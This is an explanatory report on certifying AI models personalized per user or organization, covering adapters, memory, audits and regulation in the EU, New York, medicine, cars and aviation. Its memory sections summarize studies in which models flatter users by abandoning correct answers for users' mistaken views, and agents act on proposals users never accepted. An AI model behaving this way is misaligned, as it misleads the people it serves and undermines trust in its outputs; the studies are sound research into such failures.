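# Certifying AI models that are personalized for each user or organization

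## What a certificate covers, and why a personalized model may fall outside it

Certifying an AI model means testing it against stated requirements and issuing a statement that it meets them. A regulator, an outside auditor or the company that built the model may do this. Personalizing a model means adapting it to each user or organization, for example by training it further on one customer's records or by feeding it stored notes about one person. A certificate may not cover a personalized model, because the certifier tests one version and a particular user may get output from another.

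### Models, weights and systems

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs such as predictions, rankings or text. Most current models learn from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that store what it has learned. Training adjusts them repeatedly to improve the outputs. An AI system, which is what a user interacts with, combines one or more models with a chat window or other interface, and often with content filters and other parts. These definitions roughly follow the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by an international group of experts.

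Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found no consistent line between a model and the rest of the system. They propose that the model consists of the trained parameters that form a component of the system and the architecture, which specifies exactly how those parameters turn an input into an output. Under this definition, an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a developer attaches to a shared model for one customer or task, is part of the model. The parts outside the model include the system prompt, which contains a company's standing instructions to the model, any database that the system searches for material to give the model, and memory, which is stored information about a user that the system gives the model in later conversations.

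A certifier has to consider both the model and the parts built around it, because a change to either can change behavior. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of a chatbot app, AlienChat, of producing obscene material. The court faulted the app rather than the underlying model, because parts the developers had built around the model led it to produce the material. A test of the model alone might well have found nothing wrong. Companies' own documents have also shifted their focus from the model to the system. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 but a "system card" from GPT-4 onward, and Anthropic made the same switch with Claude 3.7.

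The base model is the shared model that every customer's copy starts from. An adaptation is any change that makes the base model behave differently for one user or organization, whether or not the weights change. A variant is the adapted model as it runs for that user or organization.

### What an auditor tests, and what the certificate assumes

Standards bodies distinguish between "audit", "certificate" and "conformity assessment", though people use the terms almost interchangeably. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary that two international standards organizations maintain for all goods and services, uses "conformity assessment" as the broadest term, covering any demonstration that an object (a product, process, service, person or organization) meets stated requirements. An audit is narrower. The auditor gathers information about the object and evaluates how far it meets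 the requirements, so an audit can end in a list of failings.

A certificate is a statement issued after all this. The *Certification* page of Gaia-X, a European data-infrastructure association, uses the standard's definition of certification as "third-party attestation". The third party must be independent of whoever provides the object and must have no interest in using it. When the maker issues the statement itself, the term is "declaration". Gaia-X's *Attestation* page reproduces a note that the statement conveys assurance but is not in itself a contractual or legal guarantee.

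The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, uses "conformity assessment" in a narrower sense. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines it as the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. A system is high-risk if it is used for a purpose the Act lists as risky, such as hiring, or in certain regulated products. The definitions also distinguish the provider, which develops an AI system or markets it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses the system in its work.

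The assessment often involves no outside body. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems currently require one, according to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026 and delayed the rules for the listed uses until 2 December 2027. A European hiring tool will therefore rely on its maker's own assessment. By contrast, the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) already requires hiring tools to undergo a bias audit, "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor", which must include tests of whether the tool disadvantages people of a particular sex, race or ethnicity.

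Each of these procedures relies on tests of an audited version, the exact model and settings on which the tests ran. The certifier has to assume that the copies in use behave like the tested one. This is reasonable for kettles, because a factory makes every unit to one design. The European Union uses the same reasoning in its transitional rules for AI. If a provider lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the new requirements start to apply, further units of the same "type and model" are also exempt, as long as the design stays unchanged. The passage governs only this grace period, but it shows how product law treats copies. It contains no test for whether two copies with different adapters share a design.

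Methods for auditing AI services make the assumption as well. *CertClaim* (2026), a proposal for checking whether a coding service really runs the model it advertises, blames the errors of existing methods mostly on a "latent assumption that the deployment is static". Those methods either accuse honest providers that have made a permitted change or fail to notice a model derived from the advertised one. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) adds that one and the same set of weights can behave differently by region, user group, account state, product tier or date, depending on what the operator has wrapped around it. A finding that "model X is biased" is then incomplete until the auditor adds the configuration and the day. (The date alone may matter: *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) reports a test of whether audit results hold when the model's name stays the same and only time passes.)

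### Locked models, adaptive models and two ways to differ

This problem arose early in medicine. Hatherley and Sparrow (2023), in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, start by distinguishing locked systems from adaptive ones. The developer of a locked system fixes its parameters before any clinic uses it, while an adaptive system keeps learning from new data afterward. Adaptive systems are attractive because an implant that predicts epileptic seizures could tune itself to one patient's physiology, and a program that predicts readmissions could fit itself to one hospital's population.

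An adaptive system can differ from the one that a regulator examined in two ways. It can change over time, which Hatherley and Sparrow call diachronic evolution. Copies at different hospitals, or in different patients, can also come to differ because each learns from its own data, so the same input yields different outputs at the same moment, which they call synchronic variation. In their diagram, two hospitals install the same system and each copy goes through two rounds of learning, resulting in five distinct systems, of which the regulator examined one.

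Hatherley and Sparrow complain that almost everyone has worried about the first and overlooked the second. The literature they review is mostly about "the update problem", or how to regulate a product that keeps changing after approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addressed the same question in its 2019 and 2021 proposals, which asked manufacturers to set out in advance how a system would change. This was an early form of what is now the predetermined change control plan. When Hatherley and Sparrow wrote in 2022, regulators had approved only locked medical systems, so some of the detail is out of date.

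The complaint is still largely valid. The EU calls a change that can require a new assessment a "substantial modification", and the European Commission's published definition covers a change to a system after it goes on the market. That wording fits an update better than it fits a product whose copies differ from one another on the first day.

In the medical cases, copies of a model diverge because they keep learning. In today's AI products, adapters can make copies differ without any continued learning. A developer can train one adapter per customer, freeze them all, and run hundreds of different locked models at the same time. "Locked" means only that a model doesn't change over time, so a certificate that says the model is locked doesn't limit how much it varies across users.

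The first harm from this variation that Hatherley and Sparrow discuss is to quality of care. In a well-known case, a program for predicting deaths from pneumonia learned to rate patients with asthma as low-risk because of a true but misleading pattern in its training data. A system that keeps learning in use could acquire a similar error after approval. It may also overwrite what it learned earlier, or learn from data that an attacker has planted. Doctors, meanwhile, have to decide how much weight to give the system's output. They base that judgment on experience with the tool, which is a poor guide if the tool is subtly different at each hospital and after each update. Hatherley and Sparrow concede that clinicians already cope with equipment that varies between workplaces, but worry that these systems may change faster than clinicians can adjust.

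They argue that a system raises a new consent issue if it helps deliver treatment, as a surgical robot does, but not if it only advises. Doctors do not usually have to tell patients which software informed a recommendation. A patient who moves between two hospitals with "the same" system may face different risks at each, and a standard leaflet describes neither set of risks. The manufacturer may not be able to write a better leaflet, because it may not know the risks of each hospital's copy.

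Local learning can make a model more or less equitable. It can serve minorities whom the original training data left out. It can also leave one hospital with a copy that is more biased than the others, or that has stopped improving while they continue to. Manufacturers could sometimes remove this variation through federated learning, which trains one shared model across many sites without moving the data. But Hatherley and Sparrow point out that a single model for everyone may be mediocre everywhere, or good only for the largest group. Preventing variation can therefore also harm people, so a certifier cannot assume that requiring uniformity is the safe choice.

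They argue all of this without measuring how far copies diverge in practice, but the practical consequence they draw is hard to avoid. A regulator has to monitor a product that changes over time, and has to monitor every copy of a product that varies across users, which is expensive for everybody. More copies also make it likelier that one of them goes badly wrong.

### Four hundred employers and one audited version

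A company might sell 400 employers a tool that ranks job applicants, with a separate adapter trained on each employer's past hiring. If it releases a new base model three times a year and retrains all the adapters to match, it produces 3 × 400 = 1,200 variants a year, but only one version has been audited. A certifier who considered only change over time would count three versions and miss the differences between employers.

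To apply the warning about numbers of copies to this case, suppose each of the 1,200 variants had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious fault, independently of the others. The chance that at least one had such a fault would be 1 − 0.999<sup>1200</sup>, or about 70%. This figure is rough because variants of one base model are not independent. A test of the audited version has some chance of catching the faults they share, but it will not reveal a fault that comes from a single employer's adapter.

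New York City's rules for such tools show how an existing scheme can leave a personalized variant unaudited. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an FAQ from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, says an employer can rely on a bias audit for one year. The company in the example would release three base models in that time. The audit may pool records from many employers that use the "same" tool, but the FAQ gives no test for whether two tools are the same. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own records or is using the tool for the first time. A 401st employer with a new adapter could therefore rely on an audit that includes no decisions by its own variant. The employer, not the vendor, is responsible for making sure an audit has been done.

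Pooling can also hide a bad variant. The auditor has to calculate an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. Suppose 400 employers each have the same number of applicants, half of them men and half women. At 380 employers, the tool selects 40% of each group. At the other 20, it selects 40% of the men and 20% of the women, a ratio of 0.5. When all the records are pooled, women's selection rate is 39% and the ratio is 0.975, so the audit shows almost no disparity even though women applying to those 20 employers are half as likely as men to be selected.

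Anyone who must certify this tool, or judge a certificate that it already carries, faces a run of questions, and the answers to the early ones constrain the later ones:

1. What differs between one employer's variant and another's?
2. What should the certificate attach to: the base model, each variant, or the process that turns one into the other?
3. Which later changes can a regulator approve before anyone makes them, as regulators of medical devices now do?
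4. When does an adaptation go far enough that EU law requires a new assessment?
5. If the base model is another company's general-purpose model, able to do many kinds of task, who carries the legal duties once somebody has adapted it?
6. How many of the 1,200 variants does a tester need to examine, and how can the tester check that an update changed only what the developer meant it to change?
7. What do AI companies themselves test, and what makes them test again?
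8. When a rejected applicant complains eight months later, how does anyone show which version did the ranking?
9. Who pays if a variant that nobody tested causes harm?

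## Listing what differs between one user's model and another's

In the hiring example, each of the 400 employers had its own adapter. A real tool would probably differ between employers in other ways too. One employer's recruiters might have told the assistant to keep its answers short, another's might have connected it to a folder of job descriptions, and the vendor might have written each employer a different system prompt. A certifier needs a list of these adaptations before judging which of them the tests covered.

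The table lists adaptations from shallowest to deepest. Its last column concerns hashes, which are short strings calculated from files. Changing even one number in a file almost certainly changes its hash, so an auditor who recorded the hash of the audited weights can later check whether the same weights are running, if the company gives access to them.

| Adaptation | Stored material | Who controls it | Reversible? | Would a hash of the weights reveal it? |
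|---|---|---|---|---|
| User settings and custom instructions | A few options and a short text | The user | Yes, by deleting the text | No |
| Memory | Notes, summaries or past chats about one user | The user, within limits that the provider or employer sets | Mostly, though the same fact may sit in several places | No |
| Retrieval from a customer's documents | A searchable store of files | The customer | Yes, by disconnecting the files | No |
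| Customer system prompt | Standing instructions | The company that builds the product | Yes, by restoring the old text | No |
| Adapter | A small file of extra weights | Whoever trains it, often on a cloud company's servers | Yes, by detaching it | Only if the hash covers the adapter |
| Full fine-tuning (further training of all the weights) | A complete new set of weights | Whoever trains it | Only by returning to a saved copy | Yes |
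| Continued training on deployment data | A series of new sets of weights | The developer | Only by returning to a saved copy, which discards everything learned since | Yes, at every update |

### Adaptations made of text

Settings, memory, retrieved documents and system prompts mostly work by changing the text the model receives. When someone types a question, the software around the model places it after the company's system prompt, the user's custom instructions, some remembered facts and perhaps a few passages from the customer's files, then sends the model the whole text. Two people who type the same question can therefore send the model quite different inputs and get different answers, even though the weights are identical and a hash check of them would pass for both users.

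These texts change for different reasons. Custom instructions change when the user edits them. Memory can change after any conversation, without anyone deciding to change it. A document store can change for reasons unrelated to AI, such as when the customer revises a pay policy. A system prompt usually applies to everyone at one customer, so one edit changes many people's variants at once.

The system prompt may also be stored by the customer instead of the model provider. OpenAI scheduled its stored "reusable prompts" for shutdown on 30 November 2026 and told developers to move the text into their own application code, according to its *Deprecations* page. An auditor may therefore have to ask the customer for the prompt.

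### Adapters and other changes to the weights

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Call one of them W. Full fine-tuning can change every number in W. An adapter leaves W alone and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, B and A:

W' = W + BA

The adapted model in effect uses the matrix W'. Suppose W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or about 67.1 million numbers. B could then have 8,192 rows and 16 columns, and A could have 16 rows and 8,192 columns. Together, B and A hold 262,144 numbers (2 × 8,192 × 16), or 0.4% as many as W. The 16 is the adapter's rank, and the technique is usually called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA.

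Adapters are small enough that a vendor can keep a variant for every customer. For this one matrix, 400 adapters contain about 105 million numbers, while 400 fully fine-tuned copies would contain nearly 27 billion.

A small adapter file can still change the model a lot. BA has the same dimensions as W, so adding it can alter all 67.1 million numbers in W. The rank limits how intricate the pattern of changes can be, but not how large the changes can be. A certifier therefore shouldn't approve an adapter just because it is only 0.4% of the model.

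Adapters also make hashes easy to misread. A host can merge BA into W, which changes the file's hash, or keep the adapter separate and add it when a customer's request arrives. In the second case, the base model's file still matches the audited hash, even though the customer is using the adapted model. The auditor also needs the adapter's hash and proof of which adapter served which customer.

Even a matching pair of hashes establishes only that the weights are the same, and a new hash gives no clue to how behavior has changed. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, put fine-tuning and changes to the model's input in the same class, as interventions that can shift behavior in systematic and often unpredictable ways. They propose to speak of a shift when a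 chosen measure, such as the rate at which a model refuses unsafe requests, moves by more than a threshold that depends on the measure and the application. The definition is handy for a certifier because it works for every row of the table, whether or not any weight moved. (Testers can also measure how far an update changes decisions that it was supposed to leave alone.)

Continued training on deployment data is the least common of the seven, as far as public sources show. Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells AI monitoring tools, argues in a piece quoted by the software vendor Tessl that a few firms, such as the coding companies Cursor and Cognition, keep training their models on their own production environments. Most others, according to Voss, now adjust only the prompts and tools around a model. This training makes users' variants differ only if the developer trains separate copies.

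### What the assistants and business services offer in late 2026

The main consumer assistants personalize through text. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* page lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources of personalization. A newer version of memory continually updates a broad summary of the user, while an older one keeps a list of separate items. Users can read the summary, but OpenAI warns that it may leave things out and that the sources shown beneath an answer may not include every factor that shaped it. Someone inspecting a user's variant of ChatGPT from the outside may therefore miss some of what personalizes it.

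Removing a fact can take several steps. A ChatGPT user has to delete the saved memory, the chat it came from, and any copy in the summary, files or connected apps. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* likewise says that deleting a conversation does not delete the memory entries drawn from it. Claude saves memories by topic during a chat, so a remark can affect the user's next conversation.

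In organizations, control over Claude's memory is split between owners and employees. Memory is on by default for individual subscribers but off for organizations until an owner enables it. Even then, the owner can't view or edit what Claude remembers about each employee. The system logs the owner's decision to turn memory on or off but not an employee's edits. An employer could therefore truthfully tell an auditor that memory is enabled but be unable to look up what it contains for a given recruiter.

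Google calls its version Personal Intelligence. Venkatachary (2026) explains in *Building Personal Intelligence* that a user's emails and photos can be orders of magnitude larger than the million tokens (word fragments) that Gemini 3 could take in at once. The software therefore searches for relevant items and fits them into the model's input, which Google calls "context packing". Venkatachary acknowledges that a user who likes coffee shops may ask for a trip to Australia and get a coffee tour, and that the model may overlook a correction a week after receiving it. Google was offering the beta worldwide except in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Nigeria, and only on personal accounts.

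None of these three companies describes training separate weights for an individual user of its assistant, but what users type may still be used to train the models that everyone shares. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if the user leaves that setting on. Google trains on prompts, responses and the excerpts used to produce those responses, though not directly on a person's inbox.

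A tester can approximate an unpersonalized baseline by turning personalization off. ChatGPT's temporary chats have an "Unpersonalized" option, and Google has begun letting users switch Personal Intelligence off for a single chat. However, OpenAI notes that some safety-related uses of context continue in rare, high-risk situations even with personalization off, so the unpersonalized product may also differ slightly between users.

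Business services do change weights, separately for each organization. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* states that its Foundry service uses LoRA. In Microsoft's example of tuning an open model with 20 billion parameters, the adapters update only 1% of them. Google Cloud describes both adapter tuning and full fine-tuning to its customers, and has listed "adapter sizes" of 1, 2, 4 and 8 for Gemini. These sizes appear to be ranks, in which case the largest would add 131,072 numbers to the matrix above.

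OpenAI is phasing out self-serve fine-tuning. It closed the service to new customers on 7 May 2026 and to customers with no recent use on 2 July, and the remaining customers cannot start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. Models they have already tuned will run until OpenAI retires the base model, so a customer may keep a frozen variant only until a date that OpenAI sets. Microsoft still offers fine-tuning of GPT-4o, but deployments of the tuned August 2024 version are due to end on 31 March 2027.

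Microsoft went furthest toward making tuned models an ordinary office feature with its office assistant, Copilot. In the early-access Copilot Tuning program, it trained models for individual organizations on their own data, for tasks such as summarizing documents. Administrators could choose who was allowed to tune an agent's context, its tools or the model itself. According to a Microsoft notice reproduced in itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, tuning stopped by 20 August 2026 and was to return in another product, Copilot Studio, with a preview from September and general release from December. Agents with tuned models keep running in the meantime.

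### How much memory changes a model's answers

Researchers have mostly studied this through sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or balance. For *Recalling Too Well* (2026), Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues took 598 questions on science, medicine and everyday morality that have agreed answers. For each question, they generated a short conversation in which a user expresses a mistaken view. They then asked five models the question with no history, with the whole conversation in the input, or with the notes that one of three commercial memory systems had extracted from it. They measured the share of questions that a model first answered correctly and then got wrong by siding with the user.

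On the moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched to the user's view 5.7% of the time when it received the full conversation, and 41.2% of the time when it received notes from a memory system called Mem0. With the other two memory systems, the rates were 34.3% and 18.1%. The Mem0 notes averaged 47 tokens, perhaps two sentences. The questions had two possible answers, and GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 94.8% with no history to 55.7% with Mem0. Claude Sonnet 4.6's switching rate rose from 1.6% to 40.2% with Mem0. The effect was far smaller on the science and medical questions, where GPT-5.2's rate rose from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%.

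The main cause seems to be that the memory software's notes tend to keep the user's claim and omit the assistant's objection. When the user admitted the mistake during the conversation, Mem0's rate on the moral questions fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. When the user had been right, the models corrected 72% to 87% of their initial errors on the moral questions with the notes. So memory pushes a model toward whatever the user believed, right or wrong. Bensal and colleagues generated these conversations by machine, and human raters found about three-quarters of the moral ones at least partly realistic.

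Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used real conversations instead. Thirty-eight US students sent a study chatbot an average of 90 queries each over two weeks. The researchers then gave five models ten stories of personal conflict from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the storyteller to be in the wrong, and counted the answers that didn't hint that the storyteller was at fault. They compared answers under three conditions: no context, a student's actual chats, and a memory profile distilled from those chats.

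| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with real chats | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

The last line suggests that the effect isn't inevitable. Some of the rise also had nothing to do with the user. Llama 4 Scout became 15 points more sycophantic when the added text was unrelated synthetic conversations. In a second task, which used 10 political explanations from two of the models, context alone made no significant difference to how closely the answers matched the students' politics. The match improved only when the model could infer those politics. Jain and colleagues had another model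 judge the conflict answers, and it agreed with the majority of human annotators 81.5% of the time.

In both experiments, a condensed description of the user usually changed the model's behavior more than the raw conversation did. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by testing 13 models on 3,000 cases with a user profile, with retrieved passages from past conversations, with both, and with neither. The profile had a large effect on whether a model brought personal details into questions where they were irrelevant, while the retrieved passages had no significant effect of their own. Both affected sycophancy, but the profile had the larger effect.

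Adding a profile affected some models much more than others. On a scale where 100 means no irrelevant personal details, Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 100 to 12, but GPT-5.4-mini fell only to 97.3. Accuracy on standard tests of arithmetic, common sense and general knowledge dropped by at most 4.3%, so an auditor who reran only those tests could conclude that personalization was harmless. Telling the models to consider first whether the personal information was needed raised Claude Haiku's score from 16 to 91 when it had both the profile and the passages, but did much less to restore the range of useful options. Wang and colleagues add that some of these shifts may be welcome, since a user may want a narrower list or a gentler tone.

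*OP-Bench* (2026), another test of excessive personalization, reports that more sophisticated memory systems tend to over-personalize more. It also reports that models use more deferential wording with memory on, whoever the user is.

### Accuracy and bias across user profiles

When a regulator checks a hiring tool or another system for discrimination, the worry is that a user's profile changes the answers more for some people than for others. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models a test of emotional understanding designed for humans. A typical question asks how Kevin feels about an unexpected promotion. They removed nine of the 42 questions because annotators thought the right answer might depend on a person's background, then varied only the stored profile of the user asking. Each of the 30 profiles had an advantaged version, with money and connections,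 and a disadvantaged one.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.9% with no profile, 80.1% with advantaged profiles and 77.4% with disadvantaged ones. On the 33 remaining questions, the first drop is between three and four questions. Fang and colleagues report significant changes in 11 of the 15 models, but several were tiny. DeepSeek-V3, for example, fell from 69.7% to 69.0% with advantaged profiles. GPT-OSS 20B improved by about six points. The direction of bias also differed between models. When the researchers varied religion, DeepSeek-R1 did better for Christian users than for Muslim ones, while Qwen3 4B did notably well for Muslim users. A bias test on one base model is therefore poor evidence about a variant built on another.

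The result also depends on how the model learns who the user is. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compared explicit statements of age, gender or ethnicity with indirect cues such as a name or conversation history. It found that explicit statements in the user's message had an especially strong influence. Differences between groups were most common on questions of moral judgment and rare on the one open-ended task. An auditor who writes "I am a 70-year-old woman" at the top of each test question may be measuring an effect that seldom occurs in a product that gets the same fact from memory.

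### Agents, preferences and null results

When a model is an agent, carrying out tasks for the user, memory affects its actions as well as its answers. In *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026), agents sometimes acted on a proposal that the user had never accepted. Turning memory on raised the rate of this error by 14 percentage points in one agent system and 11 in another, both running a Qwen model. It also cut needless requests for confirmation by 24 and 12 points respectively, so a company that tested only for those requests would record an improvement. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) found that once an agent rewrites a user's claim as guidance for itself, it reuses the claim on other subjects. A recruiter's offhand opinion about one vacancy could then affect the shortlist for another.

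Users don't clearly prefer the personalized answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), annotators preferred the answer with memory in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without it in 41.9%, and rated the rest about equal. When the researchers instructed the models to personalize aggressively, annotators preferred the answers without memory 49.3% of the time. The comparisons were chosen because memory had made a substantial difference, so the figures do not describe ordinary use.

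The largest trial, Google DeepMind's *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), found weaker effects of personalization than the laboratory tests might suggest. It randomly assigned 992 people to discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot remembered earlier sessions for one group, had a summary of an intake survey for another, and had neither for a third. How competent and useful people found the chatbot, and how close they felt to it, depended more on repeated use than on personalization. The groups did differ in how they sought advice and shared information. These findings don't conflict with the sycophancy results, because they concern users' reactions, and people may not notice that a chatbot has begun to agree with them more.

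These experiments supplied the stored text through the researchers' own software or third-party memory systems, not the memory features inside ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Those products use different software to decide what to store and when to use it, so the experiments' percentages can't be applied to them. In Bensal and colleagues' tests, sycophancy rates ranged from 18% to 41% across three memory systems with the same model and questions, so a certifier would have to test each product with its own memory software running.

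## Choosing what the certificate attaches to

The ISO/IEC vocabulary lets a certificate cover a product, a process or a whole organization. For the hiring tool, the certificate could cover the base model, every employer's variant, or the vendor's process for making variants. It could also cover a set of changes that the vendor may make without seeking approval again, or the running tool for as long as somebody monitors it. To compare how much work each option takes, suppose that a full assessment of one version takes ten working days.

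### The base model or every variant

Certifying only the base model takes only 30 working days a year with three releases. The certificate shows that the shared model met the requirements under the test settings, which is useful evidence about faults that every variant inherits. It does not cover the adapters, so it would have remained accurate in the earlier example even though 20 variants were biased. This approach fails because employers will naturally assume that the certificate covers the tool they bought.

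Certifying every variant takes 1,200 assessments a year, or 12,000 working days, which is full-time work for about 55 people. It gives the strongest proof because it shows that an employer's own version passed. But the next release replaces that version after about four months, and if the tool has memory, a single conversation can change its behavior sooner. The scheme would probably fail because assessments would fall behind, and the vendor would have to either hold back updates, including repairs, or run variants that nobody had assessed.

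### The developer's process

An auditor could instead examine how the vendor trains, tests and releases adapters. Such an audit costs roughly the same for 400 employers as for 4,000. The FDA tried something similar with medical software in 2017, when it started a pilot with nine companies. It planned to appraise each company's "culture of quality and organizational excellence", shorten the product reviews of those that did well, and monitor their products once on sale.

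The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022, mainly for legal reasons described in its report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022). It had limited the pilot to nine companies because a paperwork law requires White House approval before an agency puts identical questions to ten or more. It had also limited formal use of the method to De Novo review, a route for new types of device, so few products were eligible. According to an opinion piece, Citeline's *Digital Health Precertification*, the FDA added the De Novo restriction after three senators complained in 2018 that it was exceeding its powers. A De Novo decision also sets conditions for later equivalent devices from any manufacturer, so the FDA could not confine the experimental rules to the pilot. It also could not require participants to provide extra information. It concluded that the scheme needed a new law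 from Congress.

The findings about the appraisals matter more to a certifier of AI. The FDA found that appraising a company could not replace product-specific reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. It could not yet say which low-risk devices would need only an appraisal. The early appraisals had no preset criteria. High-level summaries of them raised more questions than they answered, and the results were too vague to support decisions.

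The FDA learned from the appraisals that data on how companies' processes worked in practice were more informative than written procedures alone. It collected 250 indicators and metrics in categories such as complaints, defects and rollbacks (returns to an earlier version). An auditor could similarly ask the hiring vendor how many adapters it had withdrawn, and why.

### What a quality-management standard certifies

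Management-system standards supply the fixed criteria that the early appraisals lacked. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted one written for the EU's AI Act, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. A standard becomes harmonised when the European Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Regulators then presume that anyone who conforms to it meets the corresponding legal requirements. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that is kept updated, shows that EN 18286 was still the only harmonised standard for the Act on 21 October.

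EN 18286 mainly supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for design, testing, changes and complaints. This legal effect is narrower than the claim in the standards bodies' announcement, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), that the standard "changes everything". Standards for other areas, such as risk management and logging, are still in development, so following EN 18286 gives a provider no presumption that its system meets the requirements in those areas. ISO/IEC 42001, the older international standard for AI management, also covers an organization's procedures but doesn't bring the EU presumption in any area.

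The public draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), specified a management system, with clauses on verification, changes to AI systems and monitoring after sale. It defined quality as compliance with all of the Act's requirements for providers, which could wrongly suggest that the certificate covers the product. BSI (2026), a British standards and certification body, lists three parts of an assessment for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The first is an audit of the quality system, which does not include testing a model. The other two are a review of the technical documents and verification of models and datasets.

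For the hiring tool, a process certificate would show that the vendor has a procedure for testing adapters and follows it, but not that a given employer's adapter is fair. If the procedure doesn't test for the relevant fault, the vendor can follow it perfectly and still release 20 biased adapters.

### How car regulators tie software to an approval

Carmakers update software in cars they have already sold, and regulators certify the update process as well as approving the vehicle. Under *UN Regulation No. 156* (2021), an authority first assesses how the manufacturer manages updates and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. It then tests a representative vehicle of each type before approving that type. It cannot approve a vehicle type if the manufacturer lacks satisfactory update procedures.

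An "RX Software Identification Number" connects the approval to the software, where X stands for the regulation, such as 79 for steering. The number represents all the software that affects the car's compliance with that regulation. For each number, the manufacturer keeps a register of the software versions and their hashes, or similar check values, before and after every update. An inspector can read the number through the car's diagnostic port and look up which software the car should be running.

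Before an update, the manufacturer works out which approved systems the update will affect and whether the old test results still cover the car. If the change leads to a new or extended approval, the manufacturer must change the number. After a smaller repair the number can stay the same, but the register still records the new version and hash. A certifier of AI models needs both a number that identifies the approval and a hash that identifies the file, because with a hash alone every harmless change would look like a new product.

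The original regulation let manufacturers declare software versions instead of using these numbers. Amendments became binding on 4 June 2026 (UN notice, *Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU n° 156*, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, summarizes a working paper on the newer version, known as the 01 series (*UN R156*). By that paper's interpretation, a manufacturer that updates registered cars needs a number for every approval it assesses in the process, unless it plans no updates for that system. In September 2026 a UN working party was still discussing how to write software identification into the separate rules on braking, steering and other systems (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposed changes to GRVA/2026/27*).

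Combining two certificates has caused some problems. Germany reported a case in which one authority certified the update process and another approved the vehicle, which made assessment and enforcement difficult. It proposed that a single authority do both. The UK objected that an update process covers a manufacturer's whole organization, while some manufacturers use several authorities. GlobalAutoRegs lists discussions on vehicles built in stages by different companies. These vehicles resemble an AI product whose vendor adapts somebody else's base model.

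The hiring vendor could easily copy the register, since it would need only twelve hundred entries a year. Each variant's number would point to the hashes of its base model and adapter, the text of its system prompt, the version of its memory software and the assessment that covers them. But the car scheme assumes that a manufacturer issues each update and can assess it first. It would therefore work for an adapter or a system prompt, but not for the notes in a recruiter's memory, which change without anyone issuing an update.

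### How aviation regulators treat models that keep learning

Aviation regulators have started with models that stay fixed. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI in November 2025. It told the trade publisher Halldale, in *Navigating the Runway*, that the proposal sets boundaries by "preventing adaptive or continuous learning in safety-related AI systems". EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025).

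The US Federal Aviation Administration made a similar distinction in its nonbinding 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance. It calls locked systems "learned" AI and adaptive ones "learning" AI, and treats them as different safety problems.

A manufacturer can still improve a fixed model by training a new version away from the aircraft and having it assessed before release. This approach suits a product with a few carefully controlled versions. Applied to the hiring tool, it would rule out continued training on live decisions but still allow employers' adapters to differ.

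### A set of permitted changes

A certifier can also approve a range of changes in advance, along with the tests each change must pass. Medical regulators have developed this approach furthest, through change plans. *Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), describes a "change envelope" within which an EU medical device can change after its assessment. A notified body, an independent organization that assesses products under EU law, checks the manufacturer's plans. If a program sold to detect one kind of dementia learns to detect another, the change falls outside the envelope and the program needs a new assessment.

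The AI Act takes a similar approach to systems that keep learning. Under the European Commission's *Recital 128*, such a system's changes to itself should not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and the conformity assessment covered them.

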